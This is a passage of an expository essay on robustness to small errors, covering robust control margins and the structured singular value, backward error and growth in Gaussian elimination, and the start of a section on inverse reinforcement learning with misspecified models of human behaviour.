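Break either loop while the other stays closed, and its response is 1/s. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* reports the resulting margins: a phase margin of 90° and no upper limit on the gain, in each loop. Now let the two inputs have relative gain errors d₁ and d₂. The equations become

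- ṗ = −(1 + d₁)p − 10d₁q
- q̇ = 10d₂p − (1 + d₂)q

and the closed-loop polynomial is

s² + (2 + d₁ + d₂)s + 1 + d₁ + d₂ + 101d₁d₂.

The loop is stable if the last two coefficients are both positive. With only one error, the product d₁d₂ is zero and the loop is stable for any positive gain. When the errors have opposite signs, the term 101d₁d₂ is negative and quickly outweighs the other terms as the errors grow.

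| Gain factor in loop 1 | Gain factor in loop 2 | Constant term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | stable |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.21 | stable |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.25 | stable |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.01 | unstable |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | −0.49 | unstable |

The cause is the cancellation. An error in the first gain leaves part of the coupling from q to p in place, and an error in the second leaves part of the coupling from p to q. One leftover coupling is harmless because it creates no feedback. Two form a new loop, and if d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, each rate reinforces the other. When the gains are 0.9 and 1.1, the unstable motion takes more than two minutes to double.

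The H-infinity norm reveals the problem. For a system with several inputs and outputs, the frequency response is a matrix, and its largest singular value at each frequency is the greatest factor by which it can amplify an input vector. For the spinning body, the largest singular value of T is √101/√(1 + ω²), which peaks at 10.05. The small-gain theorem therefore guarantees stability for errors in both gains below 1/10.05, or 9.95 per cent, which is exactly the value of d at which 1 − 101d² reaches zero.

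Singular values came into control from matrix computation. According to Safonov and Fan, Gunter Stein spent a year as a part-time professor at MIT, then in 1978 assembled a team of consultants at Honeywell that included Doyle and Safonov. Discussions with Alan Laub of MIT about how numerical analysts use singular values led the team to plot them against frequency as a stability margin. The nonlinear theorist Irwin Sandberg had already used very similar conditions in feedback theory in 1964.

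The borrowing worked because people in both fields needed to know how close a matrix is to being singular (having no inverse). Numerical analysts need to know this about the equations they are solving. In control, a multi-loop system is on the edge of instability when the matrix I + L, which replaces 1 + L, is singular at some frequency. The smallest singular value of a matrix is its distance from the nearest singular matrix, so Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, treats the smallest singular value of I + L as the multi-loop version of the distance to −1.

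### Structured errors

A norm bound alone allows errors that may be impossible. If Δ can be any matrix within the bound, the set includes faults in which the command to one actuator affects another, even when the two are separate machines. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a distillation column in which two flows control the composition of two products. They allow each flow's actuator an error of 20 per cent at low frequencies, rising to 100 per cent at about one radian per minute. The loop stays stable under every combination of independent errors in the two actuators. If Δ may also mix them, the set contains plants that the controller does not stabilise, so the unstructured test rejects a design that is safe against the errors that can occur.

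Doyle introduced the structured singular value, written μ, in 1982 to remove this kind of pessimism. Pull all the uncertain parts out of the system and collect them in a matrix Δ with a fixed pattern, for example one independent error for each actuator and zeros elsewhere. Let M be the response of everything else, as Δ sees it. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with that pattern for which I − MΔ is singular),

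and μ(M) = 0 if there is no such Δ. If M includes the weights, so that every allowed Δ has size at most 1, the system is stable for all of them exactly when μ(M) < 1 at every frequency. Safonov had defined the reciprocal of μ as a stability margin in the same issue of the same journal.

A small example shows how much structure can matter. Suppose one uncertain component's output is multiplied by 0.01 before reaching a second, whose output is multiplied by 100 before returning to the first. With independent errors δ₁ and δ₂, the gain around the loop is δ₁δ₂, so the system is safe as long as both are smaller than 1. An unstructured Δ could also contain a shortcut past one component, and a shortcut of gain 0.01 combined with the factor of 100 would give a loop gain of 1. The largest singular value of M is 100, so the unstructured tolerance is 0.01, compared with a structured tolerance of 1.

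Changing the units of one signal by a factor of 100 makes both amplifications equal to 1. This leaves μ unchanged but reduces the largest singular value from 100 to 1. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, use this to compute an upper bound on μ. They search over all changes of units that respect the pattern and take the smallest value of the largest singular value. The search is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The bound is exact for up to three independent full blocks of complex errors, meaning errors that can shift phase as well as gain. For larger problems of this kind, the bound overestimated μ by about 15 per cent in the worst example that Skogestad and Postlethwaite knew of.

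Richard Braatz and colleagues proved in 1994 that computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general when some of the errors are real numbers, such as unknown masses or gains. A method that always solved the problem in a time bounded by a power of its size would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Engineers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on μ. An upper bound below 1 is still a valid guarantee, and a lower bound comes with an actual perturbation that destabilises the loop. If the bounds are far apart, the engineer doesn't know the true tolerance.

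Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder than analysing an existing one, and Packard and Doyle knew of no convex method even for minimising the upper bound. Engineers usually alternate between improving the controller with the units fixed and improving the units with the controller fixed. *Design Examples Using μ-Synthesis* (Doyle, Lenz and Packard, 1986) applied the method to the Space Shuttle's sideways control during re-entry, when its aerodynamics were poorly known.

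### Choosing the set

A guarantee is conservative if it demands more than the real errors require. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of a process whose output first moves the wrong way when its input changes. They assume that the real process may differ from the nominal model by as much as an "extreme" plant does, which is 33 per cent at low frequencies and 525 per cent at high ones. A standard tuning rule sets the controller's gain at 1.13, but this fails the robust stability test by a factor of 7.7, and the gain has to be cut to 0.31. The extreme plant itself is stable up to a gain of 0.58. The limit is nearly halved because the test covers every error of the same size, whatever its phase, and some of these are worse than the extreme plant's. If the error bound were larger still, no useful controller would pass.

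The spinning body shows another way an analysis can be too pessimistic. If a single power supply drives both actuators, so that the two gain errors are real and always equal, the tolerance is 100 per cent. An analysis that lets the shared error be complex gives only 10 per cent, because it includes errors of ±0.1j in both channels, which would destabilise the system but which a power supply could not produce.

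The set of models can also leave too much out. With a different controller, Skogestad and Postlethwaite's distillation column has a phase margin of 90° in each loop and norms of about 1 for both S and T, and it stays stable even when the input gains are wrong by almost 100 per cent. But raising the first product's composition by one unit, without disturbing the second, requires inputs of 0.399 and 0.394, whose effects almost cancel. If the first actuator delivers 20 per cent too much and the second 20 per cent too little, these inputs would push the outputs towards about 15 and 17 instead of 1 and 0. Feedback eventually corrects this, but in simulation both outputs first climb to about 2.5. The stability guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover performance. If the output gains can also be wrong, errors of just over 12 per cent can destabilise the loop.

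As with the hard disk drives, one can tell whether a set contains the errors one should expect only by knowing the physical plant. Lehtomaki remarks that there is "no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory", and models rarely come with a statement of where they stop being valid.

### What feedback has to pay for

Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that feedback cannot reduce sensitivity at every frequency. Stein (2003), in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, puts the result at the centre of control design. If the plant and controller are stable and their combined response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

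∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

At frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances, ln|S| is negative, so it must be positive at other frequencies, where feedback amplifies them. Since 1/|S| is the distance from the loop's response to −1, amplifying disturbances also brings the loop closer to instability. If the loop contains unstable poles, the right-hand side becomes π times the sum of their real parts, so there is more amplification than suppression. Stein compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

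Stein argues that hardware prevents a designer from spreading the sensitivity increase thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, although this is possible in principle. The loop would have to follow its design precisely at very high frequencies, and no hardware does. Sensors, computers, actuators and flexible structures set a limit Ω beyond which the engineer can guarantee only that the response dies away. Nearly all of the integral of ln|S| then has to fit between 0 and Ω. For one unstable pole at p, the lowest constant value of |S| over that range is e^(πp/Ω).

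For a stick balanced on a hand, p = √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration and ℓ is the stick's length. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the smallest achievable peak of |S| is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 centimetres and 13 for 10 centimetres. With the 10-centimetre stick, the response passes within 0.08 of −1, so a very small imperfection is enough to topple it.

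The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same difficulty. In some conditions its unstable pole was at 6 radians per second, while its flexible body and its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40. If the controller must also suppress disturbances up to 3 radians per second, ln|S| must reach at least (6π + 3)/40, so the peak of |S| is at least about 1.7. Stein's best design on this basis had a phase margin of 35°, but military standards required 45°. Several teams using modern synthesis tools found no acceptable design, and the aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the standard. The tools did not make the limit apparent until late in the project, although a calculation with four numbers would have revealed it before any design work.

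### Which differences matter once the loop is closed

The weight w measures how far two models' responses differ without feedback, which Åström and Murray's two plants showed to be a poor guide. The gap metric, which Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary introduced in 1980, instead compares all the pairs of input and output signals that each plant allows. In Glenn Vinnicombe's later version, the distance between two plants with one input and one output is the largest value over frequency of

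|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that a condition on how the responses wind round the origin holds. If it fails, the distance is 1, the maximum. Where both gains are large, this formula makes even big differences count for little, because feedback suppresses them. Differences count most where the gains are near 1.

Without feedback, a constant input makes the output of P₁ = 100/(s + 1) settle at 100 times the input, while the output of P₂ = 100/(s − 1) grows without limit. The distance between the two plants is only 0.02. When each plant's input is the command minus its output, they become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which are almost identical. Åström and Murray's pair, P₁ and the same plant with two extra lags, is a distance of 0.89 apart.

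A controller also has a tolerance in this metric, and it stabilises every plant whose distance from the nominal one is less than that tolerance. For P₁ with this simple feedback, the tolerance is 0.71. The distance of 0.02 is well within it, while the plant with the extra lags, which the same feedback does make unstable, is outside it. The tolerance depends on the units of the inputs and outputs, so an engineer has to scale them sensibly first. It also does not replace an analysis of particular errors. On the distillation column, Skogestad and Postlethwaite modify the controller with a method based on a closely related measure. The method gives a tolerance of about 0.7, but the loop remains as sensitive as before to errors in the inputs.

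### Errors in the controller itself

All these tests assume that the controller is implemented exactly as designed. In 1997 Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya took published controllers that were optimal or robust by H-infinity, μ and other criteria, and asked how far their coefficients could change before the loop became unstable. One was a textbook controller for the plant (s − 1)/((s + 1)(s − 2)), designed to keep the loop stable for every plant gain between 1 and 3.5 times nominal. For this plant, no linear controller can cover a range wider than a factor of 4. The controller has 14 coefficients, some as large as 380,000. Keel and Bhattacharyya found that changing the coefficient vector by about two ten-millionths of its norm can destabilise the loop.

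That figure depends heavily on how one measures the change. The list of coefficients, treated as a vector, has a length of about 750,000, so the destabilising change is about 0.16. One such change raises the denominator's leading coefficient from 3 to 3.16, an error of 5 per cent. Some coefficients are more sensitive, and an error of 0.09 per cent in the one with value −38,048 is also enough to destabilise the system. The controller is fragile by either measure, but thousands of times less so when judged by percentage error in individual coefficients, the usual measure of rounding or component error.

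The plant's gain margin shows the same weakness. The specification covered gains from 1 to 3.5, so the nominal plant is at the edge of the set, and a 0.1 per cent fall in its gain makes the loop unstable. Multiplying the controller by 1.87 would put the nominal plant in the middle, and the loop would then tolerate changes in the plant's gain by factors from 0.54 to 1.87. Keel and Bhattacharyya observe that fragile controllers usually have very poor gain and phase margins, so the routine check that Doyle recommended for LQG would catch most of them.

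The same plant can be controlled without this fragility. The much simpler controller 15(s + 1)/(s − 10) stabilises it for gain factors from 0.8 to 1.33, and the plant stays stable if any one of the controller's three numbers is wrong by 20 per cent. This controller covers less than half the range of plant gains that the textbook design does, but an engineer could build it.

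## Gaussian elimination: backward error and condition numbers

Numerical analysts faced the problem of small errors in the 1940s, when the first electronic computers made it seem possible to solve a hundred or more linear equations at once. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every multiplication and division. Solving n equations takes about n³/3 multiplications. Mathematicians disagreed about whether the accumulated rounding errors would ruin the answer, but in practice these errors almost never do. Explaining why requires separating the errors a method introduces from the sensitivity of the problem itself.

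The standard method is Gaussian elimination, which schools teach for two or three unknowns. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from the others to remove the first unknown from them, then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from the equations below it, and so on. The last equation is left with one unknown, and solving it and working backwards gives the rest.

### From 600 extra digits to 16 in all

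In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling argued that solving n equations by elimination requires n log₁₀ 4 extra digits, or about 0.6n. Bueler (2013) points out in *Review of Turing (1948)* that this means 600 extra digits for 1,000 equations. John von Neumann was also pessimistic at first. In *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948), Alan Turing complained that such beliefs had led people to look for methods of successive approximation, which were slower and had no real advantage for most problems.

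Von Neumann soon changed his mind. Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, proved rigorous error bounds for a version of elimination. The bounds cover symmetric positive definite matrices, a well-behaved class, and they handled other matrices by first multiplying each by its own transpose. With a plausible assumption about which matrices turn up, they estimated how many digits a user would usually lose:

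| Number of equations | Extra digits by Hotelling's rule | Digits usually lost, by the 1947 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 12 |

Turing reached a similar conclusion for elimination in general. His colleague Leslie Fox had applied the method by hand and seen no exponential build-up of error, which gave Turing a practical reason to doubt Hotelling. Turing found that special systems of n equations could need n log₁₀ 2 extra digits (301 for 1,000 equations), but he considered them exceptional.

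A modern computer keeps about 16 digits of each number. In *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, Urschel solved a system of 1,000 equations with random coefficients of 0 and 1, once with rounding and once with exact fractions. The rounded calculation took a hundredth of a second and had a relative error of 4 × 10⁻¹³. The exact one took 40 minutes, and some of its numerators were more than 3,200 binary digits long.

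### Forward error, backward error and the condition number

James Wilkinson gave the first fairly complete account of why this works in 1961. He judged a computed answer by its backward error, the smallest change to the problem's data that would make the answer exactly right, rather than by the more obvious forward error, its distance from the true answer. Von Neumann and Goldstine had already used the idea. They defined an approximate inverse of a matrix as the exact inverse of some matrix close to it, and their method either finds one or shows that the original matrix is too close to a singular matrix to be distinguished from it.

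The condition number of a problem links the two errors. It is the largest factor by which the problem can amplify a small error in its data. For the equations Ax = b, suppose the computed answer x̂ exactly solves a slightly different system, (A + E)x̂ = b. Subtracting this from Ax = b gives A(x − x̂) = Ex̂, and therefore

x − x̂ = A⁻¹Ex̂.

Let ‖x‖ be the length of a vector and ‖A‖ the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch one. Then ‖x − x̂‖ is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖E‖ · ‖x̂‖, which rearranges to

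‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x̂‖ ≤ κ(A) · ‖E‖ / ‖A‖, where κ(A) = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖.

The left side is the relative forward error, and κ(A) is the condition number. If E is the smallest change to A that makes the computed solution exact, ‖E‖/‖A‖ is the relative backward error. The relative forward error is then at most the condition number times the relative backward error. A similar argument for an error in b gives a bound with the same factor, κ(A). Turing introduced the term "condition number" in 1948, with slightly different formulas.

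Take the equations

- x + y = 2
- x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

whose solution is (1, 1). If the last number changes from 2.0001 to 2.0002, the solution moves to (0, 2). The right side has changed by 0.0035 per cent of its length and the solution by 100 per cent, so the error has grown about 28,000 times. The condition number of this matrix is about 40,000, which is the most that any such change could achieve. Geometrically, the equations describe two nearly parallel lines, and a tiny shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way.

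If the data are exact, a system with a condition number of 40,000 can still be solved to about 11 correct digits, using 16-digit arithmetic with a backward error near 10⁻¹⁶. But if the coefficients are measurements accurate to four decimal places, the answer could be (1, 1) or (0, 2), and more careful arithmetic would not help.

### Two wrong answers with different causes

A user normally doesn't know the true solution but can always compute the residual, r = b − Ax̂, which shows how far the computed answer misses the equations. The residual gives the backward error directly. Any E that makes x̂ exact must satisfy Ex̂ = r, so its size is at least ‖r‖/‖x̂‖, and the matrix E = rx̂ᵀ/‖x̂‖² achieves that minimum. The relative backward error is therefore

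‖r‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x̂‖).

Suppose a program returns (0, 2) for the original pair of equations. The residual is (0, −0.0001), and the backward error is 0.0025 per cent. (0, 2) would be exactly right if the coefficient 1.0001 were 1.00005. The small residual means only that the answer fits the equations well, not that it is close to the true solution, (1, 1).

Now compare a different pair of equations:

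- 0.0001x + y = 1
- x + y = 2

The solution is very close to (1, 1) and the condition number is only 2.6. Elimination subtracts 10,000 times the first equation from the second, which leaves −9,999y = −9,998. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, both numbers round to −10,000. The multiplier is so large that this rounding loses the second equation's original coefficients. The computer then gets y = 1, and the first equation gives x = 0.

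| | Nearly parallel lines | Tiny first coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 40,000 | 2.6 |
| Wrong answer | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Residual | (0, −0.0001) | (0, 1) |
| Backward error | 0.0025% | 62% |
| Remedy | better data | better method |

In the second case the error comes from the method, as the residual shows. Swapping the two equations before eliminating fixes the problem. The multiplier becomes 0.0001, and three-digit arithmetic gives (1, 1).

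Backward error analysis is useful because it separates the algorithm's error from the problem's sensitivity. The algorithm has to keep the backward error small, and an analyst can prove that it does without knowing how sensitive each problem is. No algorithm can remove that sensitivity, because it is a property of the problem. If the backward error is smaller than the uncertainty in the data, a more accurate calculation would be wasted effort.

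Computing the residual r for this check takes n² multiplications, far fewer than solving the equations. Turing recommended also using r to improve the answer, by solving the same equations with r on the right side, adding the result to the answer, and repeating if necessary. The user still needs an estimate of the condition number to turn the backward error into a bound on the forward error.

Backward error covers only some of the ways a calculation can go wrong. Von Neumann and Goldstine listed four sources of error: the mathematical model, the measured data, the replacement of infinite processes by finite ones, and rounding. They left the first to the field in which the problem arises. Backward error expresses rounding in the same terms as errors in the data, so a user can compare the two. An error in the model can be included in this comparison only if it amounts to a change in the coefficients.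 If the true relationship between the quantities is nonlinear, there may be no change to A or b that describes it.

An accurate answer can also lack a small backward error. Urschel's example is the table of products of two lists of numbers. Rounding each product barely changes the table, but usually no two lists produce exactly the rounded table.

### The growth factor

The pivot is the coefficient that elimination uses to remove an unknown from the other equations. Choosing a larger pivot fixed the problem in the second example. Partial pivoting does this at every step by swapping rows so that the pivot has the largest magnitude of the available coefficients in its column. No multiplier then exceeds 1 in magnitude.

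In Wilkinson's analysis, the safety of the method depends on one quantity, the growth factor. With partial pivoting, this is the largest entry in the final triangular system divided by the largest entry in the original matrix. The backward error is at most roughly the product of the growth factor, a modest power of n, and the rounding error of a single operation. Without swapping, entries in the second example grow from 1 to 9,999, which is enough to lose all three digits of accuracy.

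With partial pivoting, each step adds to an entry a number no larger than the current largest entry, so the largest entry at most doubles. After n − 1 steps, the growth factor is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹. Wilkinson found matrices that reach this limit. They have 1 on the diagonal and in the last column, −1 below the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. Each step adds one row to all the rows below it. With four equations, the last column goes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 2, 2), then (1, 2, 4, 4) and finally (1, 2, 4, 8).

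Urschel tried the 100-equation version with a known solution. Its condition number is only 45, but the standard solver returned an answer with a relative error of 1.86, whereas guessing zero for every unknown would have given an error of 1. Nine of the last ten computed values were exactly 0, and the program gave no warning. The right side of the equations grows along with the last column, so the solver finds the later unknowns by subtracting two very large, nearly equal numbers, and 16 digits are too few to preserve the difference. Doyle's LQG example had the same weakness.

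The inequality between the errors also gives a lower bound on the backward error. With a condition number of 45, a forward error this large implies a backward error of at least 1 per cent, compared with about 10⁻¹⁶ for a normal run, so a residual check would have caught the failure.

Turing had encountered the doubling in 1948 but believed it was harmful only when the equations were ill-conditioned, that is, had a large condition number. He derived his bound by assuming that each step adds an error no larger than some fixed ε. When the entries double at each step, arithmetic with a fixed number of digits can't keep the error below ε, so the assumption fails even for a well-conditioned matrix.

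QR factorisation is safer because it uses rotations or reflections instead of subtracting rows, which avoids the growth problem, but it takes about twice as many operations. Complete pivoting, another safer method, searches the whole remaining matrix for the largest pivot. Wilkinson wrote in 1961 that he knew of no practical case in which its growth factor had reached 8, and numerical analysts later conjectured that it never exceeds n, the number of equations. In 1991 Nick Gould found a counterexample with 13 equations and a growth factor of 13.02. Shah and Urschel (2026) proved in *Entry growth in Gaussian elimination* that the worst case eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. For 1,000 equations, however, the best upper bound that Urschel gives is about 10 million, far below the 2⁹⁹⁹ for partial pivoting.

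### Why elimination works in practice

Standard software nonetheless uses partial pivoting. In 16-digit arithmetic, its guarantee holds only up to about 50 equations (Spielman and Yu, 2026, *Large Growth Happens*), but people routinely use it on thousands. Turing suggested that it works in practice because the multipliers normally spread fairly evenly between −1 and 1, so their effects partly cancel. Sustained doubling requires a strong tendency towards one sign.

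Lloyd Trefethen and Robert Schreiber tested the method on random matrices in 1990 and found that growth was typically small. Later experiments suggested that growth is about √n. *What is the growth factor for Gaussian elimination* (2020) gives an example in which a random matrix for 1,000 equations has a growth factor of 19, a loss of little more than one digit of accuracy. Urschel drew 100,000 random matrices at each of several sizes up to 2,048 and never saw growth as large as 2√n.

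Much later, Han Huang and Konstantin Tikhomirov proved in *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting* (2022) that growth is, with high probability, at most a fixed but unspecified power of n. Trefethen had offered $1,000 for a proof that growth much above √n is extremely rare. Urschel proved this in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices* (2026), partly with the help of an AI system.

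The experiments had also led researchers to a wrong conclusion. Trefethen and Schreiber wrote that the experiments left little doubt that the probability of large growth falls exponentially, but Spielman and Yu proved that it falls more slowly. Their lower bound on the probability is still too small to be a reason to abandon the method. The experiments described typical behaviour well, but no feasible number of random trials would have revealed this slower fall in the extreme tail.

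Random matrices are also a poor model of the ones that people need to solve, which have structure. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed, makes a weaker assumption. An opponent may choose any input, and a small random perturbation then changes it. The aim is to prove that the algorithm is likely to do well on the perturbed input, whatever the opponent chose. With Arvind Sankar, they applied this to elimination without pivoting in *Smoothed Analysis of the Condition Numbers and Growth Factors of Matrices*. For a matrix A with ‖A‖ at most 1, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε in each entry, one form of their result is

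P(growth > 1 + t) < n(n + 1) / (√(2π) · tε),

where growth compares the largest row sums of the matrices rather than their largest entries. With 100 equations and ε of one in a million, the chance that growth exceeds 4 × 10¹¹ is at most 1 per cent. Growth of that size would use up nearly 12 of the computer's 16 digits, but it is much better than the 6 × 10²⁹ of Wilkinson's matrix.

Partial pivoting is harder to analyse because the choice of rows depends on the noise. Sankar's thesis bounded its growth factor by n raised to a multiple of log n, for noise that is not too small. Urschel's 2026 paper replaces log n with log log n in the exponent, which grows so slowly that the bound is close to a fixed power of n.

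*From smoothed analysis to backward error*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes two ways to read such results. In the first, the noise represents the measurement and rounding errors already present in real data. In the second, the algorithm adds the noise itself and returns the solution of a nearby problem. The second reading needs no assumption about where the data came from, but the added noise becomes part of the backward error, which an ill-conditioned problem amplifies.

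The first reading can fail when the data have a structure that real errors preserve. Many practical matrices consist mostly of exact zeros, which Gaussian noise changes but measurement error doesn't. Shah and Urschel cite 1990s examples by Stephen Wright and Leslie Foster in which partial pivoting produced exponential growth on matrices from ordinary applications. Wright's matrices came from boundary-value problems, had at most three non-zero entries in each row, and reached growth close to 2ⁿᐟ². Shah and Urschel also constructed matrices for which a natural randomised version of partial pivoting almost always produces nearly exponential growth, so choosing the pivots at random doesn't remove the danger.

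### Wilkinson's polynomial

In 1963 Wilkinson used a polynomial to show how sensitive an innocent-looking problem can be. The polynomial is

(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 20),

whose roots are the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Multiplied out, its x¹⁹ term has the coefficient −210. Lower that coefficient by 2⁻²³, about one part in two billion, and ten of the roots become complex numbers. The roots 16 and 17, for example, turn into the pair 16.73 ± 2.81i.

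To first order, changing the coefficient by a small amount t moves the root at k by t · k¹⁹ divided by the product of its distances from the other 19 roots. The factor multiplying t is about 10⁻¹⁷ for k = 1, so that root hardly moves, but it is 2.4 billion for k = 16. Because the problem itself is this sensitive, a root-finding program can return badly wrong answers even when its backward error is tiny.

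The difficulty comes from describing the roots by coefficients. The same 20 numbers are the eigenvalues of the diagonal matrix with entries 1 to 20, and adding a symmetric matrix E moves each of them by at most ‖E‖. Turing made a similar point with the equations 1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2. By his measure, their condition number is about 1. He replaced the first equation with the second plus one hundredth of the first. The solution stayed the same, but the condition number rose to about 114 because the two equations had become nearly identical. So a user who finds a large condition number should ask whether another formulation, or different measurements, would make the problem less sensitive.

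### Distance to the nearest ill-posed problem

A problem is ill-posed if its answer does not exist, is not unique, or can jump under arbitrarily small changes in the data. Linear equations with a singular matrix are ill-posed because they have either no solution or infinitely many. Numerical analysts also use the term for a problem with an infinite condition number. The double root of x² = 0 is an example. Changing the equation to x² = ε moves the roots to ±√ε, and the ratio √ε/ε grows without bound as ε shrinks to zero.

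For linear equations, the condition number also measures how close the problem is to being ill-posed. If A + E is singular, it sends some vector v of length 1 to zero, so Ev = −Av. The size of E is therefore at least the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector. This factor is the smallest singular value of A, which equals ‖A‖/κ(A), and some E attains it. Relative to ‖A‖, the distance to the nearest singular matrix is exactly 1/κ(A), a standard result that Rump (1997) states in *Bounds for the Componentwise Distance to the Nearest Singular Matrix*. The matrix of the nearly parallel lines has a condition number of 40,000, so its relative distance is 1/40,000, and changing each of its four entries by about 0.000025 makes it singular. Control engineers also based their multi-loop stability margin on the smallest singular value.

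In *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem* (1987), James Demmel explained why similar relations hold for many other problems, including finding eigenvalues and the roots of polynomials. In these problems, the condition number κ changes at a rate of at most Mκ² as the data change, for some constant M, so 1/κ changes at a rate of at most M. Since 1/κ is zero at an ill-posed problem, the nearest one is at least 1/(Mκ) away. A matching lower limit on the rate gives an upper limit on the distance. The condition number measures how much small errors grow, and its reciprocal indicates roughly how large an error would make the problem ill-posed.

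The distance to the nearest singular matrix depends on which errors are possible, as it did in robust control. One of Turing's examples is the matrix with rows (0.008, 0.006) and (−0.6, 0.8). Its condition number, as defined here, is 100, so a change of 1 per cent of its norm can make it singular. But if each entry can be wrong only by a percentage of its own value, no error below 100 per cent can make it singular, because the determinant is the sum of two products, 0.0064 and 0.0036, that both stay positive. Multiplying the first equation by 100 reduces the condition number to 1. Rump notes that finding the distance for entry-by-entry errors is NP-hard in general, as is computing the structured singular value. The reciprocal relation between distance and condition number fails for some problems, including least squares, as Rump (1999) showed.

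### Regularisation

When a problem is ill-posed or nearly so, the standard response is regularisation, which replaces it with a nearby problem that has a stable answer. The most common form carries the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Instead of solving Ax = b, it looks for the x that minimises

‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖²,

where λ is a positive number that the user chooses. The second term penalises long solutions. The minimiser is x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀb, which exists and is unique even if A is singular.

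For the nearly parallel lines, the method with λ = 0.0001 multiplies the absolute size of an error in b by at most 0.5, down from 20,000. It returns (1, 1) to within 0.0001 for the right side (2, 2.0001) and almost the same answer for (2, 2.0002), although the exact solution for the second is (0, 2).

Regularisation improves the answer if the last digit of the data is noise. If the digit is correct, the regularised answer is badly wrong, but its residual is only about 0.0001, so the residual check cannot reveal the mistake. The method pulls the answer toward (1, 1) because it is the shorter vector, and the user needs some outside reason to think shorter solutions are more plausible. A larger λ makes the answer more stable but also more dependent on that belief.

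## Inferring human preferences with a wrong model of human behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what an agent wants by looking for a reward function that explains its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for a good policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions and can fail when a robot reaches an intersection that the expert never visited. A robot that had inferred the expert's goals could still plan a route from there.

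Some people use IRL only to imitate behaviour well, so the reward they infer need not be the demonstrator's actual reward. Others use it to learn what people value so that an AI system can pursue it, and then any difference between the inferred and actual rewards matters a great deal.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, because several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which describes how people turn preferences into actions. In control terms, the behavioural model is the nominal model and the person is the real system. The tolerance is how far the person may depart from the model before the inferred preferences become seriously wrong.

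### Three behavioural models and why they are wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three models of human behaviour that most algorithms use. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

- An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). It makes mistakes, but costly ones are rarer. The temperature parameter β sets how reliably it chooses well.
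- A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its total reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices, with a weight α on the bonus.

People do not fit any of these three models, which all discount future rewards by a constant factor per step. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per step shrinks as the delay grows, describes people better. People are also often sensitive to risk, overestimate their control over chance events and underestimate inertia when they predict how objects will move.

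Researchers have built some of these biases into their models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this work and argue that building a complete model would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science. Learning the behavioural model from data is also difficult. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions are always available to an algorithm that learns the model and the reward together from one set of behaviour and prefers the simplest combination.

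More data does not fix a wrong behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the person does not decide as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the functions the algorithm can fit are too limited to represent the right answer. Under behavioural misspecification, the algorithm can still converge on a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

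### Measuring the error in a reward function

Stating a tolerance requires a distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is a poor measure of how much their preferences differ. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a huge Euclidean distance without changing any preference. For a reward function R, 0.001R and −0.001R are very close together even though they represent opposite preferences.

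Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.
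- Redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this result to define a family of distances. The version that matters here starts with all the reward functions that differ from R by shaping and redistribution, takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and divides it by that length. The result is the standardised reward s(R). The distance is then

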